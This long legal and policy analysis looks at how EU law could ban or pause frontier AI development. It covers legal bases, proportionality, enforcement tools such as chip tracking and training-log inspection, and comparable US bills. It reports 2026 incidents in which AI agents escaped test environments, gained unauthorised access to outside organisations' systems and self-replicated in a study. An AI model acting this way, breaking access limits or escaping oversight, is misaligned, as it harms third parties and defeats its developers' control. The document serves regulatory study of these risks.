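The tobacco companies made a version of this argument in 2002, saying the EU had nothing left to harmonise because it had already harmonised tar levels completely. The Court disagreed, holding that legislators must be able to adapt a law when circumstances or opinions change, even without new scientific findings. Parliament and the Council seem to have worked on this basis in 2026. In Recitals 10 and 11 of the omnibus, they justified the imagery ban by new developments and the need for clarity, without mentioning diverging national laws.

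That reasoning would support a frontier limit if the Act already harmonised development. Opponents would reply that the Act's exclusion for research before release leaves development out, so a ban on training would be a law in a new field, and supporters would have to show divergence between national laws without relying on the Act. I think the opponents have the stronger argument on drafts A and C. Draft B can at least be attached to a ban on supply.

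The 2002 judgment also suggests that a training ban could survive a court challenge if it supported a ban on sales. Draft A, the compute cap, would become a ban on placing on the EU market any model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP, and a ban on training such models in the EU would help prevent evasion. The Court has upheld a limit defined by a number, and the case for preventing evasion is stronger here because model weights are far easier to smuggle than cigarettes. This version would also cover American models sold in Europe, which the original draft does not. It would have two drawbacks for its supporters. The law would need a clause guaranteeing free movement to models under the cap, so no EU country could set a lower one. The training ban would also be open to challenge for any model with no realistic route to the EU market.

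Draft B, the ban on self-copying systems, suits the circumvention argument best. A system that copies itself out of a laboratory ends up on people's computers without anyone supplying it, so a ban on supply would not stop it. The part of the draft aimed at people who want such a system could also be based on Article 83 TFEU, which lets the EU set minimum rules on computer crime.

Draft C, the conditional pause, resembles the "provisional" prohibition that the Court allows, but the Court was discussing marketing. Requiring approval before sale would be easy to defend under Article 114. Requiring approval halfway through training would again depend on the circumvention argument.

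If Article 114 failed as a legal basis, legislators could try Article 352, which lets the EU pursue a treaty goal when no other article gives it the power to do so. Every government in the Council would have to agree, so a single country that wanted to attract AI laboratories could block the ban.

### Proportionality and the Charter

A law with a valid legal basis must also be proportionate, meaning suitable for its aim and no stricter than necessary. The Court leaves legislators broad discretion in complex matters and normally intervenes only if a measure is "manifestly inappropriate".

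The Court of Justice upheld the EU's ban on snus in *Swedish Match AB and Swedish Match UK Ltd v Secretary of State* (2004) and again in 2018. In the 2004 case, it held that technical standards, labels or restrictions on sales to minors would not prevent as much harm, since they would let a harmful product gain a place in the market. By then some experts doubted that snus caused mouth cancer, but the Court noted that the controversy had not ended. Legislators may therefore ban something while scientists still disagree about its harms, as they do about frontier AI.

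In the 2002 Pfizer case, about an antibiotic in animal feed, the EU's lower court upheld a precautionary ban but held that a purely hypothetical risk would not justify one. Supporters of a limit on frontier development would therefore need test results or incidents as well as scenarios.

Draft A is the hardest to justify as necessary, because it also covers harmless large models and the Act already has milder duties. The menthol ruling helps somewhat, because it allows one rule for a whole category. But nobody disputed that certain flavours attract young smokers, whereas compute is only a proxy for danger. Drafts B and C are easier to justify, because B forbids much less and C may only impose a delay.

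The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights adds conditions by protecting the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16) and scientific research (Article 13). A law may limit either right if it is proportionate and leaves the essence of the right intact. Companies rarely win on Article 16, because the Court accepts many kinds of economic regulation. In the snus case, it said the freedom to pursue an occupation must be weighed against its social function.

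Freedom of research is less predictable. The Court's main ruling on it, from 2020, found that Hungary had broken EU law by imposing conditions that drove the Central European University out of Budapest. Because that case concerned an institution, it gives little guidance on banning a line of research. The Court can be stricter when a law seriously interferes with fundamental rights. In 2014, for example, it annulled a directive that made telecoms companies store everyone's connection data. A university forbidden to run an experiment has a stronger complaint than a company that loses a product, but it is unclear how far a commercial training run counts as research.

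### What a development ban could take from Recital 14

Parliament and the Council knew that companies might challenge the ban on sexual imagery, and they defended it in Recital 14 of the omnibus, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. They admit that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, then explain why they consider it justified. The answers for the three drafts are my own assessment.

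| Argument in Recital 14 | A: compute cap | B: capability ban | C: conditional pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ban protects other people's rights, such as dignity and private life | Only indirectly, through the right to life | Yes: property and data, possibly life | Only indirectly, through the right to life |
| It is closely tailored, with an exception for consent | No | Yes, through the owner's permission | Partly, through its list of dangers |
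| Where a system has another purpose, its provider only needs reasonable and adequate safeguards | No, since safeguards don't make a larger run lawful | Yes, though its standard is stricter | Yes, once the authority is satisfied |
| It matches existing EU law | No, because the Act treats very large models as lawful | Yes, EU law already makes attacks on computers a crime | Partly, because the Act requires risk assessment but no permission |

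Legislators did not need to mention freedom of research in Recital 14, because Recital 12 already protected development. A ban on development could not rely on Recital 12, so its drafters would have to explain why the ban is compatible with freedom of research. Recital 13 protects red-teaming and evaluation in the case of child sexual abuse material, and a similar exception for safety testing would make draft B easier to defend under Article 13 of the Charter.

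### Military and state-run training

A compute cap in the AI Act would not bind defence ministries even if the EU deleted the Act's exclusion for national security. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and an ordinary regulation can't change a treaty. The EU can't impose the cap through its common foreign and defence policy either, because the treaty rules out legislative acts in that field.

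A government can't escape EU law just by invoking national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), France had required telecoms companies to keep customer data for national security. The Court held that EU law still applied because the duty fell on private companies, and distinguished this from measures the state carries out itself. By analogy, EU law probably doesn't cover a ministry that trains a model on its own computers, but it may cover a private laboratory that trains one under a defence contract. Even then, the treaties let states protect essential security interests connected with the production of arms.

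A developer does not qualify for the national security exemption just because it is state-run. A national computing centre that trains a model for hospitals, for example, has no national security purpose. An internal market law could cover the centre even if it does not trade across borders, because the Court of Justice held in 2003 that such a law can be valid without a link to cross-border trade in every situation it covers.

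### Bans on research elsewhere in the law

Governments have banned some research and development outright, mostly without using a risk-based law.

| Ban | Instrument | What it forbids | Part of a risk-based scheme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | EU Charter, Article 3 | Reproductive cloning of human beings | No |
| Human reproductive cloning | 1998 protocol to the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention on biomedicine | Any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another | No |
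| Biological weapons | 1972 convention, with national criminal laws | Developing, producing or keeping agents without a peaceful justification for their type and quantity | No |
| Chemical weapons | 1993 convention, with national criminal laws | Developing, producing or keeping chemical weapons | The ban is not, but the inspections are |
| Gene therapy trials that alter the germ line, the DNA people pass on to their children | EU regulation of 2014, under Article 114 and the EU's health powers | Carrying out the trial | Partly: lighter rules apply to low-risk trials |
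| Experiments on great apes | EU directive of 2010, under Article 114 | Using the animals, with narrow exceptions | Partly: the directive grades experiments by severity |

The EU condemns reproductive cloning in its Charter but does not enforce a general ban on it. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, so it does not by itself punish a scientist who attempts cloning. The Council of Europe's protocol on human cloning binds the countries that ratify it, and criminal penalties come from national law. EU internal market law addresses cloning through a 1998 directive that bars patents on processes for cloning human beings. Since the EU left even this ban mostly to national law, values alone may not be enough to justify a ban on AI development in its market legislation.

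The weapons conventions forbid development, but their prohibitions do not mention research, and both allow peaceful work on the same substances. A factory may hold a toxic chemical to make plastics but not to make a weapon. A general-purpose model can also serve good and bad purposes, so a similar rule for AI would be closer to the existing items in Article 5 than to draft A. The chemical convention also limits each country to one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals, even for peaceful purposes, which is similar to a compute cap. That limit works because inspectors can enter the sites and weigh the chemicals.

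The last two rows matter more for the EU's powers, since both laws restrict work done before any product exists and both rest at least partly on Article 114. According to the directive on animal experiments, countries' different standards for laboratories could obstruct trade in the products those laboratories helped develop. A drafter could use the same reasoning for AI if member states began to set different rules for training. Both laws also require approval before most experiments start, so draft C has a better precedent in them than anywhere in Article 5. But legislators chose these legal bases, and their choice carries less weight than a ruling by the Court.

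## Enforcing a ban on use, and what a ban on training would need

Even if a ban survives a court challenge, someone has to detect violations. Article 5 uses the enforcement system of EU product safety law, in which inspectors look for dangerous toys or machines on the market. This method suits AI products reasonably well, but to enforce a limit on frontier development, the same inspectors would have to find a training run inside a data centre.

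### Who enforces the list

Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority to supervise AI systems on its territory. Some have divided this work among many authorities, including Ireland, which designated about 15 (Euronews, 2025). The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI systems used by the EU's own institutions.

The AI Office has taken over part of the field. Under Article 75, which the 2026 omnibus rewrote, it alone supervises two groups of AI systems, according to the text on EUR-Lex:

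- Systems built on a general-purpose model, if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the model. Exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure and the courts.
- Systems that are very large online platforms or search engines, or part of one.

Grok falls within the second group because it runs inside X. National authorities supervise a small firm that sells an undressing app built on another developer's open-weight model. They also supervise an employer who uses a chatbot to track staff emotions, because the AI Office supervises deployers only if they belong to the provider's corporate group.

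This division would help enforce a frontier limit. The companies that train the largest models usually build their own chatbots on them, so most already deal with the AI Office rather than 27 national regulators.

### From complaint to fine

National procedures vary, but the omnibus sets out the AI Office's in detail:

1. Somebody complains, or the Office starts on its own initiative. Article 85, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets any person or company with grounds to suspect a breach complain, whether or not they are the victim. A national authority can also refer a case, and the Office must reply within four months.
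2. The Office asks for information. A simple request is voluntary, although a misleading answer can bring a fine. A formal decision makes an answer compulsory.
3. Officials may inspect. They can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the Office has to get it.
4. The Office sends the company its preliminary findings. The company can offer commitments, and if the Office makes these binding, the case can end without a finding of guilt.
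5. Otherwise the Office may adopt a decision that orders the company to comply by a deadline. It can also take the system off the market and impose a fine.

The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €1.4 billion. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. The omnibus extended this lower maximum to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the medium-sized category, for other breaches of the Act but not for Article 5. A company that ignores an order can also owe up to 5% of its average daily turnover for every day of delay. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine the Office sets.

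The Brussels Times reports that people can also enforce the new ban on sexual imagery directly in court.

### When the powers began

Some sources date enforcement of Article 5 from August 2025 and others from August 2026. Both dates are in the Act, for different things:

| Date | What began |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | The chapters on governance and penalties; the deadline for naming authorities |
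| 2 August 2026 | The chapter on market surveillance, which contains the powers to investigate |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI-made sexual imagery |

The Commission's 2025 guidelines gave 2 August 2025 as the date for governance, enforcement and penalties together. Simmons & Simmons disputed this in *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* (March 2025). It pointed out that the penalties chapter mainly requires member states to write rules on fines, and that Article 113, which sets the Act's dates, gives no early start to the market surveillance chapter. That chapter therefore applies from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026.

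The European Commission gave the same date in its May 2026 review, so the disagreement is over for practical purposes. For eighteen months companies had to obey the bans while no authority had the Act's powers to investigate them. It is less clear whether an authority could now fine a company that broke a ban in 2025 and stopped before August 2026. A company that kept breaking the ban is in a weaker position, because the AI Office's five-year time limit starts only when a continuing breach ends.

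### The record to December 2026

No authority appears to have announced an investigation, order or fine under Article 5 by early December 2026. The AI Office has probably not issued any such fines, since it must publish its decisions on breaches, including the company's name and the penalty. It could have opened investigations that are not publicly known, because it does not have to announce them.

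Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, write that investigations into X over Grok's sexualised images began almost immediately under the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The new ban did not exist at that point, and nobody could have used the AI Act's investigative powers even if it had.

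Many EU countries are not ready. They had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. Sixteen months later, Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had not done so and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments, according to *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, a UA.News summary of Politico reporting. That leaves thirteen of the 27 with permanent arrangements. The Commission has sent governments what it calls high-level political letters. It can also take them to court through an infringement procedure, as its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* warns, but such cases often take years.

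A country can include an authority on the list it sends to Brussels without giving it the power to inspect anyone. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) reported in June 2026 that many national authorities still lacked the legal powers to enforce the coming ban.

These gaps were visible on the first day of the ban on sexual imagery. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular "nudify" websites in the EU were still reachable on 2 December. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) repeated the figure the next morning. In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) also counted nine big sites still online. His publication, Indicator, had checked whether people could open them in at least two EU countries. The two counts may come from the same research.

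A site that is still reachable may not be in breach, because its provider may have added consent checks or filters, although Mantzarlis notes that outsiders can't verify these safeguards. But the sites' availability does suggest that most of these businesses saw no need to leave the EU market by the deadline. Entrevue expects enforcement to be hardest against services hosted outside the EU. Under the EU's market surveillance regulation, however, authorities can order a website to take down an offer if nothing else removes a serious risk, and can have internet providers restrict access if the website refuses.

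On the same day, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to send requests for information to four intermediaries, Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked how they were keeping nudify apps from spreading, whether they had assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and how they stopped users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. The requests are not accusations. A ban is easier to enforce on a product that needs customers, because the seller has to advertise somewhere and take payment. Bruna Martins dos Santos of the human rights organisation Witness wants oversight to cover payment services too, and 81 members of the European Parliament have asked the Commission to investigate companies along the whole chain.

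Four months of full powers are too few to judge whether Article 5 works. The General Data Protection Regulation began to apply in May 2018, and the first large fine, €50 million against Google in France, came eight months later. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and fined it in December 2025. A list of fines also leaves out companies that dropped a product because of the ban, so an empty list could reflect either good compliance or weak enforcement. The missing authorities are better evidence of a problem, because governments had a deadline and some missed it by more than a year. A frontier limit that relied on national regulators would have the same problem, although one that relied on the AI Office might avoid it.

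### What an investigator would find

Suppose a call centre in Lyon uses banned software to track its workers' anger. The workers can see the webcams, and they or their union can complain. The software is on the computers, the supplier has sent invoices, and an inspector can ask for a demonstration. Most of this evidence will still be there in six months.

Suppose a company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, 20% over the cap in draft A. Nobody outside the company has been hurt, and nobody has bought anything. The result is a file of weights that fits on a few portable drives and doesn't reliably show how much computation went into it. An expert could estimate the amount from the model's size and performance, but the margin of error would be much larger than 20%. The proof is in training logs, electricity bills and the engineers' memories, and the company controls most of it.

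The training run may also take place in Texas. The redrafted compute cap covers only training in the Union, so this company would not break it. If legislators instead banned the sale of models above the cap, as the tobacco cases would allow, the AI Office would have to work out how much compute the Texas run used from the model on sale in the Union. Its officials may enter only premises in the Union, and only those "of the operator concerned". A company that rents its computers from a cloud provider might argue that even a data centre in Frankfurt is outside this power, because the building belongs to someone else.

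Evidence in the EU does not guarantee successful enforcement against a foreign company. In September 2024, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American firm, €30.5 million under privacy law for scraping billions of faces from the internet. The victims were in Europe and the scraping was publicly known, but Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the law did not apply to it.

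A training ban would be easier to police than a ban on use in one respect. Anyone with modest skills can set up a nudify site, and when an authority closes one, another can open. Few companies can afford a training run of 10^27 FLOP, and all of them need an enormous amount of equipment.

### Tools for finding a large training run

The equipment needed for a training run of 10^27 FLOP can be estimated from chip speeds. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 10^15 operations a second at most, and large runs typically get less than half of that. At 40% of the maximum, a cluster of 250,000 chips would finish the run in 116 days. With servers and cooling, it would draw roughly 350 megawatts, about the output of a mid-sized gas power station. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need almost eight years. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the power needed for a given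 run falls over time.

**Data-centre reporting.** Finding the data centres is the most advanced part of enforcing a ban on training. Epoch AI tracks the largest AI data centres from satellite images and building permits, without the owners' help. The EU's 2023 energy efficiency directive already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report figures such as their energy and water use, though sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. The reports show how large a site is, but not whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions.

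The United States briefly went further with a 2023 executive order by President Biden. It required developers to report training runs that used more than 10^26 operations, and owners to report computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Measurement problems did not end these requirements, and a European version could use the same measures.

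**Chip tracking.** Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), argued that inspectors also have to track chips, or someone could build a cluster they don't know about. This is feasible in principle because very few companies make advanced chips, but many chips have already been smuggled. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China the year before. Those chips may be scattered among many buyers, which would make them much less useful for a single large training run. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip is in. Customers would choose whether to install it, so it would help honest owners prove where their chips are but do little to locate chips whose owners want to hide them.

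A cloud company knows who rents its chips and for how long, so it can calculate the most computation a customer could have done without inspecting the model. For example, a customer who rents 50,000 H100s for 90 days can't have done more than about 4 × 10^26 operations, even at the chips' top speed. The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that cloud companies verify foreign customers and report certain large training runs, but the proposal was still not a binding rule when Biden left office. This check misses developers who own their data centres, and a customer can divide a project among several providers unless someone combines their records.

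Shavit's proposal is a way to inspect training inside a data center. The chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on, and the developer would keep enough records to show how the training produced those weights. An inspector could later check the snapshots against the records. The chips would need suitable firmware, the built-in software that controls them, and developers would want proof that inspectors couldn't steal the model.

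*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices, and human sources such as whistleblowers. Because the methods overlap, cheating would mean defeating several at once. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify compliance this way, but that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. An EU rule could start sooner than a treaty between rivals, since a regulator can demand logs and punish developers for false ones. Until the stronger checks were ready, though, the rule would depend largely on what developers reported.

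### What each draft would need

The tools would help enforce some of the three drafts much more than others. The judgements in this table are inferences, since no authority has tried to enforce such a rule.

| Tool | A: compute cap | B: capability ban | C: conditional pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and data-centre reports | Show who could break the cap | Little use | Show whom to watch |
| Cloud records | Put a ceiling on a customer's total | Little use | Can warn of an approaching threshold |
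| Inspection of training logs | Needed to add up all the stages | Can reveal what the developer knew | Needed while the run is going on |
| Tests of the model | Not needed | Essential | Essential |
| Reports from staff | Useful against hidden runs | Probably the main source | Useful against hidden runs |

Draft A is the easiest to enforce if the training run is big and recent. Enforcement is harder when a developer builds on an earlier model, because the redrafted rule counts the computation behind that model too, and the developer may have bought it from a company that kept poor records or never published them. The drafters would need to add a duty to keep logs and pass them on, and a presumption against developers who can't produce them. Training spread over many sites is a smaller problem for now. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on computers across three continents,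 but by its published figures the run used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the cap.

Monitoring chips would do almost nothing to enforce draft B, because a self-copying system need not be large. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested two open-weight models with about 70 billion parameters each, a size that takes less than a hundredth of the compute in draft A to train. One model copied itself in half of the trials and the other in 90%. This was far from an escape, because the researchers had told the models to do it and given them the tools, and the copies ran on the same machine.

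Enforcing draft B would therefore mean testing models and proving what the developer knew. The AI Office can already order a company to give it access to an AI system and to preserve documents, but only for systems under its supervision, which do not include laboratory prototypes. Reports from employees would matter most. The Commission opened a confidential channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act in November 2025, and EU whistleblower protection has covered such reports since August 2026. An engineer who reports an unreleased system today is probably not reporting a breach, so the protection might not apply until training itself became a breach.

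Draft C needs the authority to act during the run. The developer has to announce that it is approaching 10^26 FLOP, stop, and wait. A cluster of the size described above would go from the first threshold to the second, 2 × 10^26, in under 12 days, and reach the third about 23 days later. At $2 an hour for each chip, leaving the cluster idle would cost $12 million a day. A developer would plan other work for the chips, but it would also press for a quick answer, and the Commission would need testers who could give a good one. In the omnibus, legislators told the Commission to provide the AI Office with adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but without prejudice to the budgetary procedure. The number of testers therefore depends on the EU's next budgets.

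## Other places in the law where frontier development can be stopped

A law can stop frontier development without banning it by name, either by setting conditions that a company can't meet or by letting an authority order a halt. Article 5 is the only part of the AI Act that bans practices by name, but the Act's chapter on general-purpose models uses both of these methods to some extent. American legislators have tried conditions on release, and in 2026 two leading developers paused some of their own work.

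### How a model enters the EU's model chapter

The heaviest duties in the chapter apply to models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to be in this group if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Commission can also designate models below this threshold, based on criteria such as their number of users or access to tools. The rules apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

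Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. A company that has planned a very large training run usually knows before the run starts that the model will meet the threshold. The provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument.

None of this makes the developer wait. A cluster big enough to reach draft A's cap in 116 days would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours. If it kept running for the two weeks allowed for notification, it would reach about 1.2 × 10^26. Article 52 only requires a notice, whereas draft C, the conditional pause, would require the Commission to answer before training continued.

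The threshold may also be too low for its current purpose. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement by the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models. They assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties, and they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold or add criteria other than compute. An outdated cap would ban models that nobody meant to ban, rather than just giving some companies unnecessary paperwork, as an outdated reporting threshold does.

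### Article 55 names development

Article 55 contains the main duties. Providers must test their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must report serious incidents and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attacks. Most importantly, they must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the models.

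Article 55 covers development, which Article 5 does not, but it sets no level of risk at which a provider has to stop. If a provider can't reduce a serious risk, releasing the model would probably breach the duty to mitigate it, so the article works as a conditional ban on some releases. The provider first judges whether it has done enough, and the AI Office can challenge that judgement later.

It is much less clear whether these duties apply while a model is still in the laboratory. Several incidents in 2026 made the question urgent. More than 700 of OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity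 test.

Officials and lawyers have given different answers:

- The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties run from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement.
- A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market.
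- Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the Commission could enforce the law from the testing phase if a provider lost control in a way that affected the internal market. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports his view alongside that of four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who say the rules do not cover research, testing or development.
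- IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that Articles 2(8) and 3(63) leave out models used for research or development before release.

The Commission's "lifecycle" reading works well for a model that ends up on sale, because its provider must show that it managed the risks of training as well as those of the finished product. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models also treat a provider's further training of a model as part of the same lifecycle, so the duties should cover retraining a model already on the market. This would help with the part of draft C about models that may not be "trained further".

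A model that never reaches the market is a harder case. The Commission relies on the effects of an escape, but the exclusion in Article 2(8) depends on whether the model has been released, not on its effects. The Commission could argue that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. However, the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an agent breaking into a stranger's server would hardly fit that definition.

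Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that opinions differ on how the AI Office can use its powers before a model is released. The critics have the better argument on the wording alone. No court has decided the question yet, but one could still side with the Commission, because Article 55 would do little to reduce the risks of development if a developer could avoid it by delaying release.

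### The Code of Practice: a promise not to proceed

The clearest rule against continuing development is in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the model chapter. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), commits signatories to proceed with a model's development, release or use only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable.

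The decision follows a set procedure:

1. The company identifies the risks. The list must include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
2. For each of these, it defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached.
3. It explains how these levels show whether the risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin for errors such as tests that fail to bring out what the model can do.
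4. If the risk is unacceptable, or is likely to become so soon, the company must act before it proceeds. It may have to hold back or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment.

Suppose a company has decided that a model able to copy itself to an outside computer would be unacceptable without stronger controls, and a test halfway through training shows that its model can do this. The company must bring the risk back to an acceptable level before it continues. This requirement is close to draft C, and it also deals with draft B's timing problem, because discovering the ability is not itself a violation.

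Under the code, however, the company sets the limit and judges its own model against it. It can also change its framework, as long as it records how and why. Signatories must send the AI Office a report explaining their decision to proceed, but the report isn't due until the model's release, when much of the training may already be over. The code's general rule covers development, but its specific steps concern release, safeguards and reassessment, and none requires a company to stop a training run.

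Most of the large Western developers have signed the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral as signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains this rule. Euronews reported in 2025 that Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation. The large Chinese developers are not on the list either.

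The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that companies that haven't signed the code must still comply with Article 55, but can do so by other means. They have not made the signatories' promise to stop if the risk is unacceptable. Signatories who break that promise do not face a separate fine, and the AI Office would have to show that they had breached the Act itself. According to the code, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

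### Article 93: the power to take a model off the market

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to act against models directly. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request that a provider:

- take measures to comply with the basic duties of all model providers
- implement mitigation measures, if an official evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU
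- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it

A company that ignores a request under Article 93 can be fined, so these requests are orders in practice. They apply whether or not the company signed the code. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider commits to reducing a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding. In a recital, the European Union describes the requests as a way to enforce the model chapter.

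Restricting, withdrawing and recalling all apply to models that are on the market or about to be. A request for "mitigation measures" might go further. Harshvardhan Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could require limits on a model's internet access until its provider fixed the safety problems. A pause in training could arguably be another such measure, but the article doesn't mention one. A company would also argue that the Act doesn't cover its unfinished model.

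The Commission may have more influence than its formal powers suggest, because a developer that risks losing the European market for its current model has a reason to slow down work on the next one. Pandit also sees a weakness here, since a provider can say it has fixed the problem, or shut down one model and carry on with another.

The Commission has not announced any measure under Article 93. Its enforcement so far consists of questions:

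- In late August it sent its first requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One group of questions was about safety. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.
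- In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the escaped agents. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Constantin.
- On 6 November, the AI Office sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents had happened and which of them were in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that formal investigations were possible, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports.

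Virkkunen told journalists that the companies do report incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked an overall picture. She added that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. In September, Soares reported that the Commission had admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report on a May incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. An authority that relies on the press to learn about escapes would struggle to decide when a training run should stop.

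| Rule | Ban, condition or order? | Does it reach training? | Does it bind non-signatories? | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 51 and 52 | None of these; they trigger duties | It counts training compute, but doesn't stop a run | Yes | Companies have had to notify since August 2025 |
| Article 55 | Condition: assess and reduce the risks | Yes on paper; disputed for unreleased models | Yes | Questions to companies, no announced finding of a breach |
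| Code of Practice | Condition that the company applies to itself | Yes | No | No signatory appears to have publicly cited it as the reason for a halt |
| Article 93 | Order, phrased as a request | Not expressly | Yes | No announced measure |

### American bills that would have barred unsafe releases

American state legislators have come closer than the EU to writing a general ban on dangerous releases. California's SB 1047, which passed the legislature in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It barred a developer from releasing such a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

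The ban also covered the company's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. Training therefore remained lawful even if the finished model would be too dangerous to release. But the bill set conditions for starting training, such as a written safety protocol and the ability to shut everything down, including the training run.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. This is the usual argument for a risk-based law that regulates uses, and it applies even more strongly to draft A, the compute cap.

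New York's legislature passed a similar clause in June 2025. The first version of its RAISE Act barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, dropped the clause and lowered the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million.

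Newer state laws rely on disclosure instead. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after his veto, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The final RAISE Act imposes similar duties and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also covers how large developers manage and disclose serious risks, and it does not revive the bar on release.

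SB 53 and the final RAISE Act both kept the compute threshold that Newsom had criticised, 10^26 operations, to decide which developers they cover. American legislators have accepted the size of a training run as a reason to require information from developers, but they have so far rejected a ban on releasing models of that size, even one that applied only when the risk was unreasonable.

The best-known proposal for conditional release in Congress is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. A developer could not deploy an advanced system without taking part in a federal testing programme, and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation. The bill doesn't require the system to pass the tests, so a company could cooperate fully, get alarming results and still release the system, unless Congress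 later set a standard.

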